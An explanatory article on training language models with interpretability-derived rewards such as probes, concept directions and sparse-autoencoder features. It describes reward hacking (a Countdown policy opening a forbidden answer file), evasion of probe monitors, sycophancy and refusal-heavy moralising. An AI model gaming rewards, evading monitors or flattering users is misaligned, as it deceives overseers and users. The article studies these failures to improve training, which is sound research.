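# Using concepts found inside AI models as rewards and training signals

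## What it means to train on a concept found inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers in stages, and converts the result back into text. Interpretability is the study of these intermediate numbers and how the model transforms them. Researchers have found patterns in the numbers that correlate with concepts such as factuality, deception or harm. Until recently they used these patterns mainly to monitor models or to adjust a model's output while it ran. Some now also use them to train models, by making a measurement of the pattern part of what training rewards or penalises.

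Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized open model from Google. In one example, a generated biography of the actress Grace Kelly described her staging plays as a child at "Kylemore Manor", a family estate that did not exist. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers) flagged the claim as a likely fabrication. The model then wrote a correction that withdrew the claim and mentioned Kelly's training at the American Academy of Dramatic Arts instead. A different probe read the internal numbers of a fixed copy of the original model as it processed the correction, and estimated the probability that the correction had dealt with the error. The reward combined this probability with scores for legibility and relevance, and training made high-scoring corrections more likely. In another example, a generated text credited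 the baseball player Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, and the trained model corrected the number to seven.

Before the training run, a stronger model with web search labelled a set of examples, and the probes learned to imitate its labels. No one looked up these facts during the run itself. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article on the same experiment, a person or a model with a search tool can check a biographical claim, but this is too slow and expensive for the number of checks that training needs. Goodfire employs Prasad and colleagues and sells interpretability tools, so it is an interested party.

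### Activations and concept directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe each layer as adding to a running total:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

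The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already there. Each layer adds to the list without overwriting it, so information from an early layer can remain readable at a later one.

Looking for a concept in a single number in the list, a "neuron", often fails because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis and that concepts can also share neurons when there are enough for each to have its own.

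Researchers therefore look for concept directions. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a concept direction is a direction in that space along which activations vary with the concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the idea's prominence to a 2013 finding that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. More recently, strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write more about the bridge.

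Whether researchers find a direction for a concept depends on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%, though the model had not changed.

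Other concepts do not fit a single line. Days of the week, for example, form a circle in some models. One concept can also have many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations and searched again. They could repeat this about 20 times in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 times in larger ones. Barez and colleagues therefore treat linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

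How well a probe works also depends on the layer it reads. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports F1 scores for probes that detect unsupported statements at every layer of several models. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Scores typically rose through the early layers and peaked in the middle or late ones. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, the best layers reached 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on a set of artificial contradictions.

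### Three ways to find a concept

A linear probe starts from labelled examples. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the activations, and fits the formula

score = w · h + b

Here *h* is the activation, *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds *b* to get the score, which a logistic function can turn into a probability. Fitting the probe changes only *w* and *b*, not the model. Some probes are more elaborate, such as those of Prasad and colleagues, which combine the activations of a whole phrase.

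The usual measure of a probe's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Prasad and colleagues report 0.94 for the probe that tells fabricated claims from supported ones, and 0.88 for the probes that grade corrections and retractions.

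These figures measure only how well the scores rank examples. To act on a score, someone must also choose a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, on text from the trained model, the detection probes were right about 85 to 88% of the claims they flagged but caught only 56 to 61% of the fabrications. A reward that uses the size of the score also needs calibration, meaning that about 70% of the examples with a score of 0.7 have the property. Prasad and colleagues checked calibration separately.

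A difference of means needs labels too, but no fitting. The researcher averages the activations from texts with the concept, then subtracts the average from texts without it. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the concept were harm. Two harmful texts give the activations (2, 1) and (6, 5), with an average of (4, 3). Two harmless texts give (−1, 0) and (3, 4), with an average of (1, 2). The difference of means is (3, 1). The researcher scores a text by multiplying its activation by this direction, number by number, and adding the results. The harmful average scores 15 and the harmless average scores 5, so a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 10.

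| Text | Activation | Score along the difference of means (3, 1) | Score of a probe with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Harmful B | (6, 5) | 23 | 1 |
| Harmless A | (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 |
| Harmless B | (3, 4) | 13 | −1 |

The difference of means puts two of the four texts on the wrong side of 10, while the probe classifies all four correctly. This happens because both numbers also rise and fall together for some reason unrelated to harm, such as the length of the text. The probe cancels this shared movement by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives the second number a negative weight even though harm *raises* it on average. So although the probe detects harm better here, the difference of means more accurately describes how activations change with harm.

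Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, another study from Goodfire, apply this distinction to training. To stop a model's decision from depending on a concept, training should constrain the direction of change. In their test on an image classifier, the difference of means worked better for this than the probes they tried.

With a probe or a difference of means, the researcher names a concept and then looks for it. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round: it finds features without labels, and people name them afterwards. It is a separate network in two parts. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Its training minimises

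rebuilding error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

so that a larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. A person or an automated system then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a name. The name is an inference from examples and can be wrong. Barez and colleagues also list technical faults, among them duplicate features and general features that stay silent because a more specific one has taken over part of their work.

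### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning is one way to use scores to change a model's behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how this works for language models. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns probabilities to possible answers to a prompt. It generates an answer, and the prompt and answer together make one rollout. A reward function assigns the rollout a number, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with new rollouts. The number may come from a program that checks a calculation, or from a reward model trained to predict human judgements. If it is computed from activations, it is an internal reward.

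Most implementations also hold the policy near its starting point, the reference model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Suppose the policy gives an answer a probability of 0.02 and the reference gives it 0.005. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the answer's reward falls by about 0.14. KL is the average of these logarithms over the answers the policy generates. The penalty is largest for text that the reference model would almost never write, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

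The KL penalty cannot repair a faulty reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits the damage by limiting how far the policy can move, but the policy still maximises the same flawed score. Some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. One method trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses that model to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with the reference model as the baseline.

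All of these methods optimise a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. On a programming benchmark, Fel and colleagues note, a model that reads the unit tests (the small programs that check the answer) may earn the same reward as a model that solves the problem. Lambert describes a softer failure, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Preference data that favours supportive answers over accurate ones can reinforce such replies.

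More generally, Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this for reward models in 2023, in work that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises. They trained policies against an imperfect reward model and also scored the results with a stronger one. With enough optimisation, scores from the stronger model fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as the amount of over-optimisation. A probe is also an imperfect measure fitted to a limited set of examples, so the same concern applies.

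### Monitoring, steering and training

The same concept direction can serve three purposes, each with different requirements. In monitoring, a probe scores the model's activations as it runs and flags high scores. Monitoring doesn't change the model, and the probe's score only needs to correlate with the concept.

Steering changes activations at run time, usually by adding a multiple of the direction, without changing the weights. For steering to work, the direction has to influence the output as well as correlate with the concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the effects were roughly linear for small additions and tapered off as the additions grew.

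Training on a probe's score changes the model's weights, so the effects persist after the probe is removed. The probe also has to be more reliable for training than for monitoring. In monitoring, the probe only misses the errors that happen to occur, but a model rewarded for text that the probe misjudges will produce more of it. Training can also change the model's activations, and so change how the probe's score relates to the concept.

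People disagree about whether developers should accept that risk. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum question, repeats a common warning that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it, and asks whether Goodfire is managing this danger properly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that such training optimises a model against the instrument used to observe it, and propose measuring what happens to the instrument.

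The disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether researchers have found the concept they meant, since a label such as "harm" or "truth" may fit the examples without matching the intended concept. The second is whether training changes the model's behaviour or only the concept's measured score. If the score falls while the unwanted behaviour continues, that is evasion. The third is monitorability, which is how well a specified kind of detector can still read the concept from the model after training. The fourth is how an internal reward compares with one that developers specify through a program, a rubric, written principles or labelled preferences.

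## How an internal reading becomes a training signal

Once researchers can read a concept from a model's activations, they can use that reading to change the reward, the loss, the choice of training examples, or the activations themselves while training adjusts the weights. Some of these routes make evasion easier than others.

Fel and colleagues describe many of these routes as one constrained problem. Training should make the task loss as small as possible while keeping a measured violation below a tolerance ε. In practice they turn the constraint into a penalty:

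total loss = task loss + λ × violation

The task loss might be the error in predicting example texts or, in reinforcement learning, the negative of the average reward. The violation is a number, zero or higher, computed from a probe or a concept direction. λ sets the weight of the violation relative to the task loss. With λ = 0.4, a change that adds one unit of violation still lowers the total loss if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.4, so the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out.

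### Subtracting a score from the reward

In reinforcement learning, the most direct route is to subtract the concept's score from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × score

Developers who want more of a concept add its score to the reward. The probe can also supply most of the reward. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's probability by the ratings for legibility and relevance, so a correction that scored badly on any of the three received almost no reward.

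Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, work out what the subtraction does when training also includes a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference model's probability × exp(reward / β)

Subtracting λ × score from the reward divides this quantity by exp(λ × score / β). If λ and β are both 0.1, and two answers are alike except that one scores a point higher for the unwanted concept, that answer is about 2.7 times less probable than the other under the best policy.

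In practice, training moves towards this policy in small steps, often by comparing several rollouts for the same prompt. Fel and colleagues trained a model this way on a number game called Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A file that the model is forbidden to open contains the exact target. A correct answer earns 1.0 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, and a failure earns 0. A rollout's probe score is the highest score among its tokens. The researchers standardise these scores within each group of 32 rollouts by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then subtract 0.4 times the result from the task reward.

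Suppose a group of four rollouts has a mean probe score of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.22. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

| Rollout | Task reward | Probe score | Standardised score | New reward | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
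|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the forbidden file | 1.0 | 4 | 1.63 | 0.35 | +0.28 | −0.38 |
| Solves honestly, first attempt | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Solves honestly, second attempt | 0.9 | 1 | −0.82 | 1.23 | +0.18 | +0.50 |
| Fails without cheating | 0 | 1 | −0.82 | 0.33 | −0.73 | −0.40 |

The penalty makes training discourage the cheat, which it would otherwise encourage as much as the best honest solution. But standardised scores always average zero, so penalising one rollout raises the scores of others. As a result, training punishes the clean failure less than before and favours the honest solution that took two attempts over the one that took only one.

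Now suppose the policy learns to cheat in a way that scores only 1 on the probe. The scores are 1, 2, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the honest first-attempt solution is the outlier. Its reward falls to 0.31 and its advantage to −0.42. The cheat's reward rises to 1.23 and its advantage to +0.51, the highest in the group and nearly twice what it would be without the probe. Standardising makes the error worse because it magnifies whatever differences remain. One extra point on the probe lowered a rollout's reward by 0.33 in the first group and lowers it by 0.92 in the second.

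Fel and colleagues reduce the 0.4 when the task rewards in a group are closer together than they were at the start of training. If all rollouts earn the same task reward, the penalty disappears. This limits the probe's influence when the task reward doesn't distinguish between rollouts, but it would not help in the second group, where the task rewards are as far apart as before. In the actual Countdown runs, the penalty nearly eliminated the cheating.

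The score doesn't have to represent a named concept. In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score reasoning that reached a correct answer above reasoning that did not. The network's inputs are activations and attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted the group's average score from each rollout's score and added a fraction of the difference to the advantage. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 61.7% to 65.1%. Average accuracy per attempt barely changed, from 45.5% to 45.7%.

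### Two ways to lower the average score

When a model generates its own training text, its average score can fall because it writes different text or because the same text now gets a different score. Fel and colleagues separate these effects in the gradient of the penalty, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. In simplified form:

gradient of average cost = average of (cost × gradient of the rollout's log-probability) + average of (gradient of the rollout's cost)

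The cost is the penalty based on a rollout's score. The first term changes which rollouts the model is likely to generate. The second changes the model's activations on a given rollout, which changes the score even if the text stays the same.

Suppose a policy cheats half the time, and that cheating scores 4 while honest solutions score 1. The average score is 2.5. If the policy cheats only 20% of the time, the average falls to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. It also falls to 1.6 if the policy still cheats half the time but cheating scores 2.2. The penalty is the same in both cases, although the policy cheats less only in the first.

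Developers can keep only the first term by detaching the score, which means treating it as a fixed number when calculating the weight update. Prasad and colleagues and the Countdown recipe above do this. If the score stays attached, training sends a gradient through it and changes the activations directly. This can also change behaviour, because later layers use the altered activations to produce the next token, but training can now lower the reading directly, whether or not the behaviour changes.

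Libon and colleagues used an attached score as their main training signal in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). Their models wrote answers to prompts, and a probe scored every token, with positive scores indicating harm or dishonesty. For a single probe the loss was

average over tokens of max(0, 1 + score) + β × KL(base model ‖ trained model)

A token scoring 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token scoring −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. Training therefore pushes a token's activations toward the safe side of the probe's boundary only until its score reaches −1. The researchers computed the KL term on a fixed set of ordinary exchanges.

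The same route works in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict existing texts. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, added a toxicity probe's output to the ordinary prediction loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × probe's toxicity probability

The data set fixes the texts, so the gradient of this penalty has no first term, and the penalty can fall only through changes in the activations. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on toxic online comments, then had it respond to 100 other toxic comments. The model gave toxic replies to 38 of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 35 after fine-tuning with the penalty. A difference of three replies in a single training run is weak evidence of any effect.

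A loss can also target features from a sparse autoencoder. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) addresses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. The method first fine-tunes a copy of the model in the ordinary way, which makes it misaligned, and finds the features whose activity shifts on 44 test prompts. It keeps those that can both induce and repair the misbehaviour when researchers steer with them. This test matters because suppressing a feature that merely accompanies misalignment might not change what the model does. The method then repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, adding a penalty when the selected features move from their original levels in the harmful direction.

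### Which model supplies the score

The model being trained can still affect a detached score. If the activations come from the current model, every update changes the probe's inputs, so a probe with fixed weights can become inaccurate even though no gradient passes through it.

One response is to keep updating the probe. Libon and colleagues compared a probe with fixed weights, one updated slightly after each change to the model, and one fitted from scratch each time. With the fixed probe, the reading soon fell while harmful answers continued. With the updated probe, harmful answers fell substantially. To update it, the researchers ran the original labelled texts through the current model and fitted the probe to the new activations. This tracks changes in how the model represents those texts, but it doesn't add examples of new kinds of harmful answer that the model may have started to write.

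Another response is to use a frozen reader, a fixed copy of a model that reads the trained model's text and supplies the activations for the score. This differs from what Libon and colleagues call a frozen probe, whose weights stay fixed while the model it reads keeps changing. With a frozen reader, the score of a given text cannot change during training. Prasad and colleagues chose this arrangement to make evasion harder. The reader can also be a different model. In one version of Countdown, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model read the rollouts of a 9-billion-parameter one.

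Reading activations from a frozen copy of the original model requires an extra pass through every rollout, and a developer who also used the copy after training would have to keep two models in memory. Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes could read the trained model instead. They generated 32 possible corrections for each error and used the probes to choose the best. The success rate was about the same whichever model the probes read, so the trained model was sufficient on its own. They ran this comparison with a single random seed, and their training had not directly optimized the trained model's activations.

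The main limitation of a frozen reader is that it receives only text, so it cannot detect representations that leave no trace in the trained model's answers. An ordinary reward model has the same limitation, although the reader's probe is much smaller and uses representations that the reader already has. Training can also produce text that the reader scores wrongly. In long harmlessness runs, Fel and colleagues saw answers turn into lengthy moralising or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were not very useful.

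### Choosing examples by their scores

An internal reading can also determine which examples the model learns from. To make preference pairs, Wehner and Fritz used the original model to generate five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then used a probe on the model's activations to estimate the probability that each response was toxic. For each comment, they labelled the response with the lowest probability as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization. They used the probe only before training, so later changes in the model's activations could not alter the labels.

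The toxicity rate on the 100 test comments fell from 23% to 14% with labels from one probe, to 15% with labels from ten probes together, and to 11% with labels from an ordinary text classifier. Wehner and Fritz expected the classifier to do at least as well as the probes, because toxicity is easy to recognise in text and the same classifier had supplied the labels for fitting the probes. They intended toxicity as a test case for traits such as dishonesty, which may be hard to detect from the text alone. Again they ran each condition only once.

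Data filtering uses the score to remove whole answers, phrases or single tokens, or to give them less weight. Suppose the preferred answers in a preference data set are more accurate but also contain more emojis. If a filter removes the examples or tokens in which emojis predict the preference, the model can still learn accuracy from the remaining data.

Filtering training data works only if the unwanted concept appears in identifiable examples. Fel and colleagues found that a model could learn sycophancy from preference data in which less than 1% of the examples looked sycophantic, and filtering did little to prevent it. Filtering also discards anything useful in the examples it removes.

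### Steering and ablation during fine-tuning

The methods above change what training encourages without altering the model's activations while it generates text. Researchers can also alter the activations during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers prompt a model to show the trait or suppress it, then take the difference of means between the two sets of responses. They do this for five pairs of contrasting prompts and average the results.

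One use of the vector is preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers add the vector at every token throughout fine-tuning and stop adding it when the model goes into use:

activation during fine-tuning = ordinary activation + α × persona vector

Lambert explains that when researchers add the trait they want to prevent during fine-tuning, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the fine-tuning texts are sycophantic, and fitting them requires a reading of 5 along the sycophancy direction, where the original model has 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 3. If the researchers add 3, the weights don't need to supply it, and the reading returns to 2 when the addition stops. If they add 5, fine-tuning changes the weights to offset the surplus of 2, and the reading is 0 when the addition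 stops.

Steering at run time instead subtracts the trait from a finished model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares this with preventative steering for sycophancy and hallucination, at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. To check for side effects of preventative steering, it also measures compliance with harmful requests at each strength.

A prompt can have a similar effect. In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it afterwards. The model can learn to show the trait in response to the instruction rather than as a general habit. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) built steering vectors from the activation changes that such prompts cause, then compared the gradients from steering with those from prompting. The gradients were most alike when steering was weak and diverged as it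 became stronger, so strong steering changes training in ways that the prompt does not.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a concept's representation from the activations during fine-tuning. For a direction *v* of length 1, the usual way to do this is a projection:

new activation = activation − (activation · v) × v

In an invented example, a harmful text has activation (6, 5) and a harmless text has activation (3, 4), a difference of (3, 1). Removing the direction (3, 1) turns both activations into (−0.9, 2.7), so later layers receive the same input for both texts and fine-tuning cannot build on the difference. Fine-tuning may, however, create the difference again in another direction. In a simplified linear model, Fel and colleagues prove that the weights feeding the removed direction receive no gradient, but a new encoding starts to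 grow elsewhere if the concept still helps with the task.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that reward penalties, filtering, steering and inoculation prompting all have the same effect in principle, which is to account for the unwanted concept in some other way so that training does not reinforce it. The derivation assumes that the rewarded properties are statistically independent. In a practical test, the researchers altered training data for 5% of prompts so that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became, for example, overconfident, or brought up goblins in unrelated answers. All four methods reduced these traits substantially, but filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence. A second test covered formatting habits such as bold text and emojis, which the model had learned from an existing preference data set. Token filtering and reward penalties worked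 best against these habits, which involve only a few tokens.

In both tests the researchers knew in advance which trait they wanted to remove, so the results do not show how well the routes would work on a trait nobody had noticed. Many of the researchers also contributed to Goodfire's other papers on internal rewards.

### Penalising reliance on a concept

A model can represent a concept without expressing it, or express it without basing a particular decision on it, so Fel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A rule about expression limits how much of a concept appears in the model's output or activations, while a rule about reliance limits how far a decision depends on the concept. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, for instance because the résumé mentions it, but its score should stay the same if only the gender changes. A model that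 refuses harmful requests has to rely on the concept of harm to recognise them, but must not express harm in its answer.

Another model can read a résumé and see that it mentions gender. It cannot tell from the text whether the screener's score depended on it. A penalty on reliance therefore has to examine the screener's own computation, and a frozen reader cannot replace it. Fel and colleagues measure how the score *s* responds to changes in the activation *z* along a concept direction *v*, and penalise the square of the result:

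violation = average of (response of s to changes along v)²

They tested several versions of this measure. One removes the gender component of the activation and measures how much the score changes. Another replaces that component with the one from a different applicant. A third, the gradient, measures how much the score would change if the activation moved a very small step along *v*.

Suppose a screener's score is 2 × experience + 0.5 × gender, where both quantities are components of its activations. The gradient along gender is 0.5 for every applicant, so the penalty, which is the gradient squared, is 0.25. Training can remove this penalty only by reducing the 0.5 to zero, which leaves gender readable in the activations. A variant multiplies the gradient by the gender component before squaring. For an applicant whose gender component is 3, the product is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. Training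 can remove this penalty by shrinking either the 0.5 or the gender component itself, so the variant may erase the concept even though the aim was only to stop the model from using it.

Fel and colleagues saw both outcomes in an image classifier. They trained it on 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. Without a penalty, the classifier was right only 51.6% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. Penalizing reliance on the background raised this to between 93 and 97.7%. Penalizing the plain gradient left the background readable inside the model, while the variant that multiplies the gradient by the component largely erased it. They also had to re-estimate the background direction every 100 training steps, because training moved the information elsewhere when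 the direction was fixed.

The penalties worked because the researchers showed each of 64 birds over both backgrounds, which supplied information that the training labels lacked. A résumé screener would need similar examples, in which gender changes and everything else stays the same. If the direction also carries information about, say, career breaks, the penalty will suppress that too.

### Using a probe to predict the reward

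A probe can also help reinforcement learning without deciding what earns a reward. The advantage compares a rollout's reward with a baseline, which is an estimate of what the policy would usually earn on that prompt:

advantage = reward − baseline

If a policy usually solves a problem 75% of the time, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.25 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.75. The Countdown recipe uses the group's average reward as the baseline, which takes many rollouts per prompt to estimate well. An alternative is to train a second large model to predict the reward, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

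*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces that second model with a linear probe. Its method, POISE, generates two answers to each prompt, and a program checks whether each is correct. The probe predicts the expected reward from the model's activations over the prompt and the reasoning, and from measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. POISE updates the probe throughout training, using the reward of one answer as the target for the prediction made from the other.

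An inaccurate baseline makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change the average direction of training, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer being evaluated. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the baseline is *b*. On average, updates from correct answers raise the probability of success in proportion to 1 − *b*, and updates from wrong answers raise it in proportion to *b*. These proportions add up to 1, so the value of *b* doesn't affect the average update.

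But the probe reads the reasoning as well as the prompt, so its prediction depends on the answer. POISE therefore computes the baseline for each answer from the other answer's activations. Because the two answers are sampled independently, neither baseline depends on the answer it is used for.

The benefit is that each batch can cover more prompts. For a batch of *B* rollouts with *m* rollouts per prompt, Choi and colleagues show that

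variance of the update = (variance within prompts + m × variance between prompts) / B

A smaller *m* gives a steadier update if the baseline is equally good. Choi and colleagues trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on tasks ranging from mathematics to tabular reasoning. With the same computing budget, POISE outperformed DAPO, which used eight rollouts per prompt and the group average as its baseline.

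An error in this probe does much less harm than an error in a probe that supplies the reward. To cheat in POISE, a model would have to fool the program that checks its answers. It would gain nothing by changing the probe's prediction, because that prediction only sets the baseline for a different answer.

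## The case for using internal concepts as rewards

Supporters of internal rewards mainly want to use them for goals such as getting the facts of someone's life right or disagreeing with a user who is wrong, where no program can check the answers as one can in POISE. They argue that the rewards that developers now use for these goals are poor substitutes, and that a model's activations often contain better information.

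Part of the argument is that some outputs, such as biographical claims, take too long to check during training. Corrections are harder to check than claims, because the checker has to confirm both that the original error is gone and that the replacement is true. Prasad and colleagues call a task open-ended if checking the result precisely is too expensive or infeasible. Their training run needed grades for 32,768 corrections at every weight update.

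Supporters also argue that models represent things they don't state. Earlier studies found information in models' activations about whether a claim is false, which models don't seem to use properly when they write. Prasad and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A model may not reliably identify when a task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Its previous training may have rewarded fluent, confident errors because fact-checking was too slow to include. Or the computation that detects a false claim may have little influence on the computation that produces the next word. If any of these conjectures is right, training only has to make the model use information it already has, rather than teach it new facts.

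Finally, outputs can look right for the wrong reasons. The bird classifier described earlier could label all its training pictures correctly from the background alone, and rewarding only correct labels would not discourage this. Human ratings have a related weakness, since people often prefer answers that agree with them even if they don't want a sycophantic model.

### An early attempt: penalising sycophancy

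In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried to correct this weakness inside the reward model. A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a score, so it has activations that a probe can read. They fitted a linear probe to about 400 labelled answers and subtracted λ times the probe's output from the reward. They set the weight λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt, which left the original reward with more influence than the probe.

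The first data set always labelled agreement with the user as sycophantic, which taught the probe to penalise all agreement. To correct this, the researchers added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

In one test of sycophancy, a model commented on poems. The prompt included a statement that the user liked the poem, a statement that the user disliked it, or neither. GPT-4 then judged whether each comment made with the user's opinion was more positive than the one made without it. If the opinion made no difference, comments would be more positive equally often whether the user liked or disliked the poem. For Starling-LM, an existing chat model, comments were more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 percentage points.

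Papadatos and Freedman tested their penalty by best-of-N selection. They had a model write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the gap widened under the original reward from a 13-billion-parameter reward model but narrowed when the penalty was added. A smaller reward model already reduced sycophancy without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

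So the probe could pick out less sycophantic answers from those the model had already written. About a quarter of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems, which made the test easier. More importantly, choosing among answers doesn't change the model's weights, so the model had no chance to learn to write sycophantic answers that the probe would miss.

### Intentional design

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's co-founder and chief scientist, set out a more ambitious programme in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He describes ordinary training as guesswork, in which developers choose the data and the objective, train the model, evaluate it, adjust their choices and start again. In control theory this is an open loop, like a heater on a timer, because nothing measures the result while the process runs. McGrath proposes "intentional design", a closed loop like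 a heater with a thermostat. Developers would use interpretability tools to measure what the model is learning from each example and adjust training as it happens.

His main example is a text in which a model solves mathematical problems while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate these effects, McGrath uses features from a sparse autoencoder. For each feature he calculates

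effect on the feature = average over tokens of (feature strength × (feature direction · gradient))

The gradient here measures how much a small change in the activations would change the training loss. A feature gets a large value if it is active in the text and its direction lines up with the gradient. In McGrath's example, the affected features include mathematics and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with the task.

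Because the features have names, a person could ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the training system could work out which features to leave alone. McGrath also imagines a second language model that examines the features for every training example and decides, according to a written constitution, what the first model should learn. A reward in reinforcement learning is only a number, so McGrath wants training to use the extra information in an expert's comments, such as which part of an answer was wrong.

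He acknowledges that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as generating the same solutions in plain English. But he claims intentional design can work on each example inside the training loop, without additional data.

According to Goodfire, removing the direction for pirate speech from the gradient does not stop the model from learning pirate speech. The model learns to represent it in another way, as can happen with concept ablation, because doing so still helps it predict the training texts. This failure illustrates McGrath's central principle of not fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

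*Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes the alternative as shaping the loss landscape. Developers should change what reduces the loss instead of blocking the model's response to it. Preventative steering, which McGrath lists among his inspirations, works this way because it makes learning the trait reduce the loss by less.

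McGrath writes that some algorithms can teach the mathematics without the pirate speech, but he doesn't describe one for this example. He also acknowledges several limitations. Current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours. Sparse autoencoders represent concepts as straight directions, but many concepts have a more complicated structure. Methods for interpreting gradients are still crude, long rollouts contain more information than current tools can handle, and a feature's meaning may drift during training.

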